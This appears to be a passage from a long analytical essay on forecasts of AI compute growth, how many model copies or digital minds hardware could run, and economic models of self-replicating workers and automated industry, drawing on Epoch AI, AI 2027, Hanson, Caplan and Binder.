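| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (delays between steps that must follow one another) | at most nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

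Running a finished model takes no training data, and separate copies don't have to wait for one another, so only the power and chip ceilings limit how many copies can run as well as training.

The power estimate started from about 40 gigawatts of US data centers of all kinds in 2024. Growing 15 percent a year, that would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the largest supply would have a third of the 30 and could put 80 percent of its share, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run.

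The model used a range of likely values for each input. This matters because several uncertain limits together are tighter than any one of them. Suppose power and chips each have a 50 percent chance of allowing a run of a certain size. If the two are independent, the chance that both allow it is only 25 percent. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, since companies that invest in one will invest in the other. If the two limits had that correlation, the chance would be about 34 percent.

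Epoch AI estimated that the largest feasible training run under all four limits would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's and enough to continue the 4x trend. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

Epoch AI's assumptions about chips have held up well. It assumed that production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year and that chips would get 44 percent faster each year. New computing capacity would then grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year, and the actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5x. At the time of the forecast, TSMC had announced that its packaging capacity would grow 60 percent a year through 2026, but it nearly doubled that capacity in 2025.

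The forecast's power assumptions were much too low. It assumed that American AI data centers would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, or 47 percent a year, which implies about 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. By then the world's AI data centers had reached about 30 gigawatts. Even if only half of that capacity was in the United States, the American total was more than twice the forecast.

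Epoch AI deliberately assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted. But in the same report it calculated that if AI companies paid for all the gas plants they needed, their hardware costs would rise only about 20 percent. It expected the cost of power to reach 40 percent of the cost of chips by 2030, as chips got cheaper. Developers have since ordered 75 gigawatts of their own generating equipment, and memory has become a tighter limit than power worldwide.

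### Newer projections

Epoch AI has since become more confident. In its report *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Owen (2025) considers investment costs as well as data and power, and judges that developers can probably overcome each obstacle by 2030.

In May 2026 Epoch AI projected the world's capacity to serve a fixed model out to 2032 by assuming it would keep growing 3.4x a year, which multiplies capacity about 1,500-fold over six years. At 2.5x a year, it would grow about 240-fold. The higher projection includes no physical limits and is probably a poor guide to the second half of the period. If chips keep doing 40 percent more work per unit of energy each year, it implies about 6,000 gigawatts of AI data centers at the end of 2031, five times all the generating capacity in the United States.

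*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow much sooner. It forecasts 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028, compared with 5 gigawatts if the trend since 2022 continued, and 5-gigawatt systems between 2029 and 2031. It also predicts that once a company uses 10 gigawatts, half for training and half for serving models, its largest training runs will grow little faster than chips get cheaper. Construction plans fit the 2028 forecast, since the largest planned site, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment in May 2028.

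### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Romeo Dean, who wrote its compute forecast, concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be the tightest limits on chip production through 2027. He thought the raw output of both could double each year, but cut the growth rate to 1.65x because newer chips are harder to package and need taller memory stacks. He also expected chips to improve 1.35x a year for the same area of silicon, so computing capacity would grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

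After that, Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year. Total growth would then be about 1.7x a year, the same rate that the expansion of lithography machines seems to allow once AI chips use all the wafers they can.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
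| Chip stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million sold, at 2.6x growth |
| AI data-center power, 2025 | 15 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts |
| AI data-center power, 2026 | 29 gigawatts | about 44 gigawatts |
| AI data-center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | annual rate approaching $1 trillion |

The world has built more than Dean expected in nearly every row of the table. His chip forecast for 2025 was close, but he expected those chips to use about 830 watts per H100-equivalent, including the rest of the data center. Thirty gigawatts spread over 20 million H100-equivalents is 1,500 watts each.

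Dean's forecast of the leading company's share of total computing power was also fairly accurate. He predicted that around the start of 2026 the leader would use 9 percent of 18 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, with Anthropic likely above 1 million and OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic. Dean also predicted that the leading company would spend $30 billion to $40 billion on computing in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

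Estimating how many copies the chips will run is much less certain. Dean calls his split of computing power within the company "a best guess not an informed forecast". For the last quarter of 2027, he gives 35 percent to research experiments, 22 percent to generating training data, 20 percent to training, 13 percent to customers, 4 percent to monitoring and 6 percent to running the AI researchers. Generating data, serving customers and monitoring also mean running models, so copies of some kind, including the AI researchers, use about 45 percent. The table covers only the AI researchers.

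| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

Total output grows 3.7x over the year, while the computing power assigned to these copies grows 2.5x. The rest of the growth comes from the model shrinking to a fifth of its size. The scenario also assumes that the model improves from the level of an average human researcher to superintelligence over the same period. That is an assumption about software, so it can't be tested against chip sales records.

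The forecast's headline figure of a million copies at 500 words a second also implies about 2.6 times the total output its own table shows for the fourth quarter, perhaps because the table gives quarterly averages.

Dean based the copies and speeds on a chip that didn't exist, a large processor that the company would design itself for serving models. By his arithmetic, a thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies of the 10-trillion-weight model at 45 tokens a second. They could instead run 1,000 copies 30 times as fast, at 1,350 tokens a second, but total output would fall by 93 percent. Both calculations assume that the chips reach their full rated memory speed. In Epoch AI's fitted model, Kimi K2.6 reached only about 30 percent of the rated memory speed of the chips it ran on. If Dean's chips did no better, they could run at most about a third as many copies at the same speed.

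### Why the lowest limit can mislead

Taking the lowest limit assumes that companies must use inputs in fixed proportions. In practice they can often use more of what is plentiful and less of what is scarce.

Suppose a company has 200,000 chips but only enough power to run 100,000 at full speed. Under the minimum rule it runs 100,000 and leaves the others idle. But a chip uses much less power when it runs more slowly. Take a simple case in which a chip at a fraction *s* of full speed needs *s*² of its full power. If the company has *n* chips and enough power for *P* of them at full speed, it can run all of them at

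*s* = √(*P* ÷ *n*)

and its total output, measured in full-speed chips, is

*n* × *s* = √(*n* × *P*)

With 200,000 chips and enough power to run 100,000 at full speed, each chip runs at 71 percent of full speed. Their total output equals that of about 141,000 chips at full speed, which is 41 percent more than the minimum rule gives.

The difference in growth rates is just as large. If the supply of chips grows 2.5x a year and power 1.5x, output under the minimum rule grows only 1.5x a year and doubles every 20 months. If companies run the chips slower, output grows by √(2.5 × 1.5), or 1.9x, and doubles in less than 13 months. This can't go on for many years, because even an idle chip uses some power. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion in computing equipment per gigawatt, the extra output also costs about 1.7 times as much as the same output from a new site. Companies would run chips slower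 only if they couldn't get the power for a new site soon.

Model designers can make similar trades, as with Kimi K2.6's compressed cache, which saves memory at the cost of extra arithmetic.

Epoch AI expects that if demand for tokens outgrows supply, the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. Companies would also work harder to serve models efficiently. A hardware shortage could therefore reduce the number of copies of the largest models while the total number kept rising.

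Epoch AI's 2024 model tried to include one kind of substitution, in which developers short of power train for longer. It did this by correlating the length of a training run with growth in power. But the published correlation seems to have the wrong sign. It is positive, which makes long runs more common when power is plentiful. The error would widen the range of results more than it would shift the middle.

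The minimum rule can also overestimate growth. Forecasters may leave out the input that turns out to be scarcest, and separate estimates can count the same resource twice. For example, one forecaster may assume there are enough electricians to build power plants, and another that there are enough to build data centers, when there aren't enough for both.

Forecasts that start from past growth rates avoid some of these problems, since those rates already reflect whatever substitutions people found. That may partly explain why Denain and Rivière's historical cases implied more humanoid robots by 2030 than their count of factories and parts did. The lower figure is safer to plan around, but the count behind it can't account for substitution.

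### What experts expect of digital minds

None of these forecasts covers how many digital minds people would choose to make. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked about this more directly in *Futures with Digital Minds*, for which they surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only those whose capacity for welfare (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) was at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

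The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030, 40 percent by 2040 and 65 percent by 2100. For the questions on growth, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how many years it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

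| Humans matched | Median answer | Mean answer, without "never" | Median of the best peer forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years | 0 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years | 1 year |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years | 2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years | 9 years |

The means are so much higher because relatively few respondents expected growth to take hundreds or even thousands of years. The last column covers the quarter of respondents who best predicted how others in their field would answer an earlier question. Caviola and Saad warn that these accurate predictions may only show who knew the kind of people taking the survey.

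The hardware figures give a rough check on the medians. Some respondents assumed that a digital mind would need about 10^15 operations a second, a common guess for what the human brain does. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 at 8-bit precision, so the 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 could run about 100 million such minds if they did nothing else. At 2.5x growth a year, the stock of chips could run a billion after two and a half years and a trillion after about ten.

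The median estimate of five years to reach a billion digital minds therefore looks possible with ordinary hardware growth, even if digital minds get only a tenth of the chips. Reaching a trillion in ten years is much harder, because at the usual gains in efficiency it would take more than 14,000 gigawatts, about 12 times the generating capacity of the United States. If the first digital mind arrived in the late 2030s, the chips already in place might run far more copies from the start.

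One argument in the responses was that there may be enough "effective" computing power for a trillion minds as soon as the first one exists. It relied on estimates that the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6x a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. But the computing power used for training can grow faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of them. The gains from algorithms help only if they also reduce the computation each digital mind needs.

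Respondents saw other limits besides hardware. Some expected energy to run short around 2030 on the present path, and others pointed to weak demand or government bans. One described a world that creates a million digital minds within five years without much thought, and gave three possible outcomes. People might realize what they had made and stop, so that the population reached a billion only centuries later. If the minds wanted to reproduce, the population could pass a billion within another couple of years. Or a catastrophe could destroy the infrastructure they run on.

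A digital mind that runs faster or feels more intensely than a human might have the welfare capacity of several humans, so the total could pass a threshold with fewer minds. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human welfare capacity would contribute much to the total in the first ten years.

The sample is a weak basis for exact numbers. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through their own field's networks, and most respondents had some connection to effective altruism, the forum LessWrong or AI safety, where people tend to take digital minds seriously. One respondent pointed out that assuming a first digital mind by 2040 also favors fast growth, because if somebody can make one that soon, making more is probably easy. Several respondents said they were especially unsure about these answers, and one found it "near impossible to put numbers" on anything past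 the first five years.

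## Economic models of copyable workers

Economists have tried to look further ahead than most of these forecasts, to an economy that manufactures its own workers. The most detailed work is by Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who has written about brain emulations since the 1990s. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of emulations ("ems"), he settles on an economy that doubles every month, compared with about every 15 years for the world economy today.

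Hanson supports that figure by extending a pattern in the history of economic growth and, separately, by arguing that once companies can copy workers, growth depends on how quickly machines can build more machines.

### Extending past jumps in growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. He found three periods of fairly steady growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Ten years later he gave rounded doubling times in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

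| Period | Doubling time | Speedup over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250x |
| Industry | 15 years | 60x |

Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own range, a week to a month, is faster than these rounded figures imply.

Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the data behind them are poor. Open Philanthropy notes that Hanson relied mainly on figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who inferred those for the distant past from population estimates. *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration rather than separate periods.

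The dates Hanson has drawn from history also vary widely. In 2001 he cited a median projection that the economy would switch to doubling every one or two years around 2025, which hasn't happened, though he warned that the uncertainty was large. His 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* put the change about 150 years away, and in 2008 one of his comparisons pointed to 2075.

The bigger problem with using this method to estimate hardware growth is that it leaves out how the hardware would be built. It would give the same doubling time whether a fab took two weeks or two decades to build.

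### Why copying workers might speed up growth

Hanson's other argument does depend on hardware. Its premises are roughly these:

1. An em can do most of the jobs its original could do.
2. A copy can start work immediately, with no childhood or training.
3. The number of workers can therefore grow as fast as factories produce computers and bodies for them.
4. Someone will pay for this hardware as long as each copy earns enough to cover its cost.
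5. Ems and their machines can make everything else an em needs, including power plants, cooling and buildings.
6. All this equipment can produce a second set equal to itself within weeks or months.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains how the fourth premise works. An em lawyer who expects to earn more than she needs to live on could make a copy and lend it the money for the computer it runs on. She or others like her would keep doing this until lawyers' wages fell close to the lowest that any capable em would accept. Even if most ems refused to live on so little, wages would still fall, because a few willing ems could make enough copies to meet demand.

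The monthly doubling comes from the last premise, and Hanson's evidence for that premise is weak. In a passage of his book reprinted by Econlib (2016), he cites 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

But an em economy would also have to reproduce computers, and AI chips ship about 16 weeks after fabs make their wafers. If demand doubled every month, fabs would need to make wafers for 13 times as many chips as customers were receiving. That might be possible with enough fabs, but each fab takes at least two years to build. In two years of monthly doublings, the economy would grow to 17 million times its original size.

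### The 2001 growth model

Hanson's formal model gives much slower growth than his book. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he starts from a standard equation for yearly output, *Y*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

*A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labor, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how much output depends on each input. Labor is the sum of human workers and machines able to replace them:

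*L* = *H* + *U*

People can consume output or invest it in more capital, computers and machine workers:

*Y* = *C* + *K*′ + *P* × (*M*′ + *U*′)

*C* is consumption, *P* is the price of a computer, and a prime marks the amount added each year. An ordinary computer and a machine worker cost the same.

An investor who buys a computer gives up interest on the money, and the computer loses value as newer ones get cheaper. If the interest rate is *I* and computer prices fall at a rate *p*, a computer bought at price *P* has to earn (*I* + *p*) × *P* a year. Nobody builds machine workers while human workers cost less, but once computer prices fall far enough, investors build as many machine workers as the economy can use.

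The model then gives two formulas for economic growth, *g*, where *a* is the growth rate of general technology and *n* is the growth rate of the human population.

- before machine workers: *g* = (*a* + α*n* + γ*p*) ÷ (1 − β − γ)
- after machine workers: *g* = (*a* + (α + γ)*p*) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson's example sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves 1 percent a year, the population grows 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 0.347.

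- before: (0.0100 + 0.0038 + 0.0069) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3 percent a year
- after: (0.0100 + 0.0936) ÷ 0.23 = 45 percent a year

These are continuously compounded rates, so the economy first doubles every 16 years and then every 18 months. If people still wanted humans for some services, such as waiting tables, and human labor kept an exponent of 0.05, the later doubling time would be 27 months. If all three exponents were a fifth higher, and general technology improved more slowly so that today's growth rate stayed the same, the later doubling time would be less than 6 months.

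The number of machine workers grows faster than the economy, at *g* + *p*, because each one keeps getting cheaper. In the main example it grows about 2.2x a year, doubling roughly every 10 months. The world's AI computing capacity is already growing slightly faster than that, but largely because companies are devoting a rising share of their spending to it. In Hanson's model that share has stopped rising. If investors in the model want a return equal to economic growth, they put 27 percent of world output into computers each year and 50 percent into other capital. Actual capital spending on AI in 2026 is almost 1 percent of world output.

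### How well the assumptions hold up

Nearly all the extra growth in Hanson's example comes from falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant, the economy would grow 4.3 percent a year (0.01 ÷ 0.23) after the switch to machine workers, the same as before. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips per dollar has grown about 30 percent a year, compared with 41 percent in the example. At the slower rate, the economy would double every two years. For it to double every month with the same exponents, computer prices would have to halve about every five weeks.

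Prices can also rise during a shortage. Analysts expect this to happen with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2027, and ems would need a lot of memory.

Hanson also tried a version of his model in which production experience makes computers cheaper and improves technology generally. To match past growth, he assumed that each doubling of accumulated experience with computers cuts their price by 46 percent. The results are then extremely sensitive to labor's exponent, which falls as machines take over human work. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Hanson used the simpler version for his main results.

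Both versions assume that investors can build capital instantly, which fits fabs very badly. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose every unit of capital produces *R* units of new capital a year, all of it reinvested, but each new unit takes *T* years to become productive. The growth rate then satisfies:

*g* = *R* × e^(−*gT*)

| New capital per unit of capital each year | Doubling time with no delay | With a 3-month delay | With a 2-year delay |
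|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.2 months | 7.5 months |

The delay matters most when the machines are very productive. An economy that would otherwise double in less than a month takes seven and a half months if its factories need two years to start working. Even with a delay of only three months, capital would have to produce 67 times its own amount each year for the economy to double every month.

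Ems might shorten the delay. Hanson expects most of them to think much faster than humans, so they could design a plant or settle a contract in far less time. But faster thinking saves less time on physical steps, such as the weeks it takes to process a wafer in a fab.

Hanson's treatment of energy and cooling relies on computers that don't exist. In 1994 he imagined an em in a body 7 millimeters tall that ran about 260 times as fast as a human mind and used 16 watts. He gave it 10^15 bits of memory and a nanomechanical computer, a hypothetical machine that computes with moving parts the size of molecules. Nine of Nvidia's 72-chip racks could hold that much memory, but with the rest of the data center they would draw about 1.9 megawatts, or 120,000 times as much power as Hanson's em. It's also not clear that they could run the em at 260 times human speed.

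Hanson also thought billions of these tiny ems could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. One billion of them would need 16 gigawatts, more than a third of the total capacity of the world's AI data centers in late 2026.

Hanson's cost estimates are closer to present hardware, at least for the early copies. In 2008 he guessed that the first em might cost billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, the HBM for the em he described in 1994 would cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million. Cutting that cost a thousandfold would take 26 years if hardware performance per dollar improved 30 percent a year. An em that needed more memory than he assumed would cost proportionally more.

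The 2001 model also leaves out wear, but this matters little. A constant rate of breakdown raises the yearly cost of machines but doesn't change the steady growth rate in Hanson's formula. If the stock of computers doubled every month, only one in 4,096 would be more than a year old, so it would hardly matter whether a computer lasted three years or ten.

### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague, called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would slow an em economy, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and suitable locations. Humans, working at human speed, would have to do any crucial job that ems did badly, he argues. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's yearly growth rate.

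Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have made the same argument before the farming and industrial revolutions. He accepts that obstacles could delay the start of the em era, and that people would have to remove many delays that they tolerate today. But he thinks they would have a powerful reason to remove them, because fast growth might let one city or nation dominate the world.

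In a rejoinder, also for Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He considered one in a million a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, even if ems arrived. He predicted, without surveying them, that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth data would agree.

In his summary for Econlib, Caplan goes further and claims that the world economy will never double in even a year. He hadn't named a bottleneck, and in a comment below the summary, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which one could prevent this no matter how far technology advanced. Lithography is a good candidate for the near term, since its capacity grows only about 1.3x a year. But that rate reflects a human workforce and a cautious supplier, so it doesn't show what a mature em economy could do.

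Another of Caplan's readers, Bill Woolsey, asked why anyone would want an economy that mostly built computers for more ems. Hanson answered that ems would live at subsistence level, and that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to survive. For ems that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. The whole economy would therefore depend on the industries with the longest lead times.

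The evidence on lead times supports Caplan's case against monthly doubling, at least with any known way of making chips, but gives much less support to his claim about yearly doubling. In his later *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan still expected only a few extra percentage points of annual growth. Hanson's estimate has varied slightly. He told The Jim Rutt Show that an em economy could double roughly every month, but a newer post of his, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, predicts a doubling "every few months or faster".

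### When the last missing piece arrives

To make ems, people need powerful enough computers, detailed scans of a brain, and models of how its cells behave. At first, the order in which these arrive could matter as much as the speed of later growth.

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined how the growth of a digital population depends on which required technology is developed last. If it is sufficient computing power, the first copies are few and expensive. If it is the software or the brain scans, plenty of cheap hardware may already be in use, and a large population can appear suddenly.

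Hanson's investment rule shows how different the two cases could be. With interest at 10 percent and computer prices halving every two years, an em's hardware has to earn about 45 percent of its price each year, not counting electricity and repairs. If computing comes last and the hardware for one em costs $2.2 million, only jobs that pay about $1 million a year or more are worth filling with copies. Prices would have to fall for more than six years before jobs that pay $100,000 are worth filling too.

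If the software comes last, when the hardware for one em costs $2,000, each copy has to earn only about $900 a year. Investors then want copies for almost every job at once.

At present prices, ems look closer to the first case. Hanson's 1994 em would have to earn between $670,000 and $840,000 a year to cover the cost of its memory alone. AI models look closer to the second, since existing racks can run many millions of copies of a model like Kimi K2.6. A new model that could do most jobs, and needed no more hardware per copy, could spread as fast as operators freed racks to run it.

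Hanson expected the cell models to take longer than the computers or the scans. He had argued in 1994 that delaying ems would make their arrival more sudden, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. A ten-year delay would make room for about 200 times as many copies on the first day if the world's computing capacity grew 1.7x a year, and about 9,500 times as many if it grew 2.5x a year. Early ems would also run faster and gain experience sooner, so Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job.

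A sudden early increase in the number of copies could easily be mistaken for fast growth in hardware. If the first copies used a thousandth of the world's suitable chips, their number could double every month for ten months without any new chip plants.

Growth would then slow to the rate that fabs and power plants could support. So Shulman and Bostrom's expectation of very fast reproduction fits the first wave of copies much better than later waves.

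### Newer models

Hanson's basic idea appears in many later models. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labor very effectively. More capital produces more output, and investors can turn that output into more capital without waiting for more people to be born.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results often depend on a precise assumption about returns. Growth eventually settles down if doubling all the capital a little less than doubles output, but accelerates without limit if it more than doubles output. The objection applies strongly to Hanson's version with learning, where a tiny change in one exponent made this difference. It matters less for his main example, which assumes diminishing returns and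 still gets growth ten times as fast because computer prices fall.

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model combines a growth model with a model of how computing power drives AI development. It includes adjustment costs, which make investment more expensive when companies try to expand quickly. This is more realistic than Hanson's assumption of instant production, but it may still make fast expansion too easy. A company can pay extra to finish a data center sooner, but it currently waits more than a year for an EUV machine even if it has the money.

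Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) focus on automated research, including research on hardware. In their model, progress in one field can make research in another more productive, so feedback loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth may cause it together. Automated hardware research might let fabs get more computing power from each wafer before anyone builds a new plant, though gains that need new machines or processes would take longer.

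*The AI industrial explosion* examines how fast the economy's existing equipment could reproduce itself without human labor. *The industrial explosion* tentatively suggests that robots could double their numbers in about a year with current physical technology, much slower than Hanson's figure of one month.

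## Estimates of the doubling time of automated industry

If robots and AI systems did all the work in factories, mines and power plants, industry could grow as fast as its machines could make more machines. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimate how fast that would be. They expect three stages, in which AI systems first direct human workers, then robots run factories without people, and eventually very small machines build almost anything.

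Davidson and Hadshar think physical output could rise about tenfold in the stage when AI directs workers. Better instruction would double each worker's output, better management would triple each firm's output, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. Growth after that depends on how quickly robots and factories can reproduce themselves, and they make two estimates of this.

### Two estimates of about a year

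One estimate divides the value of US manufacturers' buildings and equipment by the value those manufacturers add in a year. Davidson and Hadshar print the figures as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but they must mean trillions, since all private plant and equipment in the country is worth about $27 trillion. That total comes from official accounts used in *The AI industrial explosion*, a series by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

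Davidson and Hadshar treat this ratio, 2.1 years, as the doubling time, then shorten it to a year or less because they expect AI systems to manage the machines better than people do. But 2.1 years is too long even without better management. If owners reinvest output as it appears, the new machines start producing too, so capital grows at a continuous rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.48 = 1.4 years.

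Accounting for other omissions pushes the estimated doubling time back up. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 percent. If the average for manufacturing were 9 percent, growth would fall to 0.39 a year and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. Manufacturers also buy ore, electricity and transport, so the mines, power plants and roads that provide them would have to double as well.

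The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would repay its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as well as the best people do, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to between one and two years, because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If owners normally spread that cost over ten years but the robot population doubles every year, the factory has to pay for itself about ten times as fast. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. They then shorten the estimate to about a year, because AI systems would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

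A robot's payback time is weak evidence of how fast automated industry could double, and Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight than the manufacturing ratio. The robot's earnings depend on today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. A quick payback gives investors a reason to order robots, but doesn't show how fast steel mills and machine-tool makers can supply the parts. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, yet in his model the economy that builds those robots takes about a year to double.

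Davidson and Hadshar describe their overall result as "on the order of a year" in one place and "a few years" in another. The longer figure is easier to defend for the first robots, which would have to work in an economy built for people.

### Every industry at once

The mathematician John von Neumann published a fuller method in English in 1945. His model includes everything an industry and its suppliers need, and calculates the fastest rate at which all of it can grow together.

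In a hypothetical economy with only two industries, a factory needs $1.50 worth of machines and 20 cents of electricity to make $1 of machinery a year. A power company needs $5 worth of machines to supply $1 of electricity a year. If we count only the factory's machines, growth could reach 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 a year, a doubling in about 12 months. But the 20 cents of electricity requires another $1 worth of machines at the power company, which lowers growth to 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 a year and lengthens the doubling time to 21 months.

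With many industries, the calculation becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *A* records what each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* what it must replace because of wear, and *B* the capital it needs. The maximum growth rate is the highest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

Binder solves this with US government tables for 398 industries in 2017, adding one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centers. He assumes full automation but no other new technology. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times in months. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

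| What the calculation includes | Present working hours | Round-the-clock staffing | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects the doubling time of a robot economy to fall between the two right-hand columns. Robots and computers add little to the doubling time because they are cheap compared with the factories around them. With round-the-clock staffing, robots and computers at ten times the assumed cost would raise it only from 10 months to 18. Data from other rich countries give similar doubling times when labor is free, from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany.

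These rates apply only after the economy's mix of output has changed. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of US output today and would make up 17 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a summary for general readers, estimates that electricity production would take about four years to double from its present level and another two years to double again.

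The tenfold gain from AI-directed workers also looks too high under the model. Even if every plant ran every hour of the week, growth would be little more than twice as fast. Binder also cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets only about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, well below the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better management.

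In the same part of the series, Binder estimates that an automated economy could double in four to eight months with production methods better suited to robots. It could do without offices, use cheaper buildings that wear out sooner, and return to methods that need more labor and less machinery, some of them from 1947. The most convincing change is removing what exists only for human workers, which brings the doubling time to about nine months, assuming shortened delays. The savings from cheaper buildings and machines are much less certain, because he took the limits for each type of building and machine from an AI model's engineering estimates. Older methods could help make steel, but there are none from 1947 for making AI chips.

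Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to yearly growth, while Binder cites Carl Shulman as expecting much more radical change. Binder's calculation supports Shulman's view if machines can do all the work, but it can't show whether they will. A reader commenting on Forethought's podcast about the series similarly complained that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

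### What delays cost

New capital does nothing until someone has delivered, installed and tested it. The delay formula applied earlier to Hanson's economy works here too, with *a* for the new capital that each unit produces in a year and *L* for the delay in years:

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

With *a* at 0.48, the manufacturing figure, the doubling time is 1.4 years without a delay and 2.5 years with a two-year delay.

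The formula can also be turned around to find how productive capital must be for a chosen doubling time *T*:

*a* = (ln 2 ÷ *T*) × 2^(*L* ÷ *T*)

| Doubling time | No delay | 3-month delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 67 | 34,000 | 140 million |

Even if new factories could start work with no delay, the economy would double every month only if capital produced its own value every six weeks, about 17 times as fast as US manufacturing does now. Higher productivity can't make up for a long delay. With a two-year delay, raising capital's yearly output tenfold, from 0.48 times its value to 4.8, cuts the doubling time only from 30 months to about 10. Monthly doublings would therefore require nearly every kind of factory to start work within weeks.

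*L* is somewhat shorter than the usual construction time because, as Binder points out, a builder buys materials throughout a project. In a two-year project, the average dollar is spent about one year before completion. Binder uses average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Lengthening these to six months and two years, respectively, raises the doubling time under round-the-clock staffing from 11 months to 18, before any allowance for depletion or consumption.

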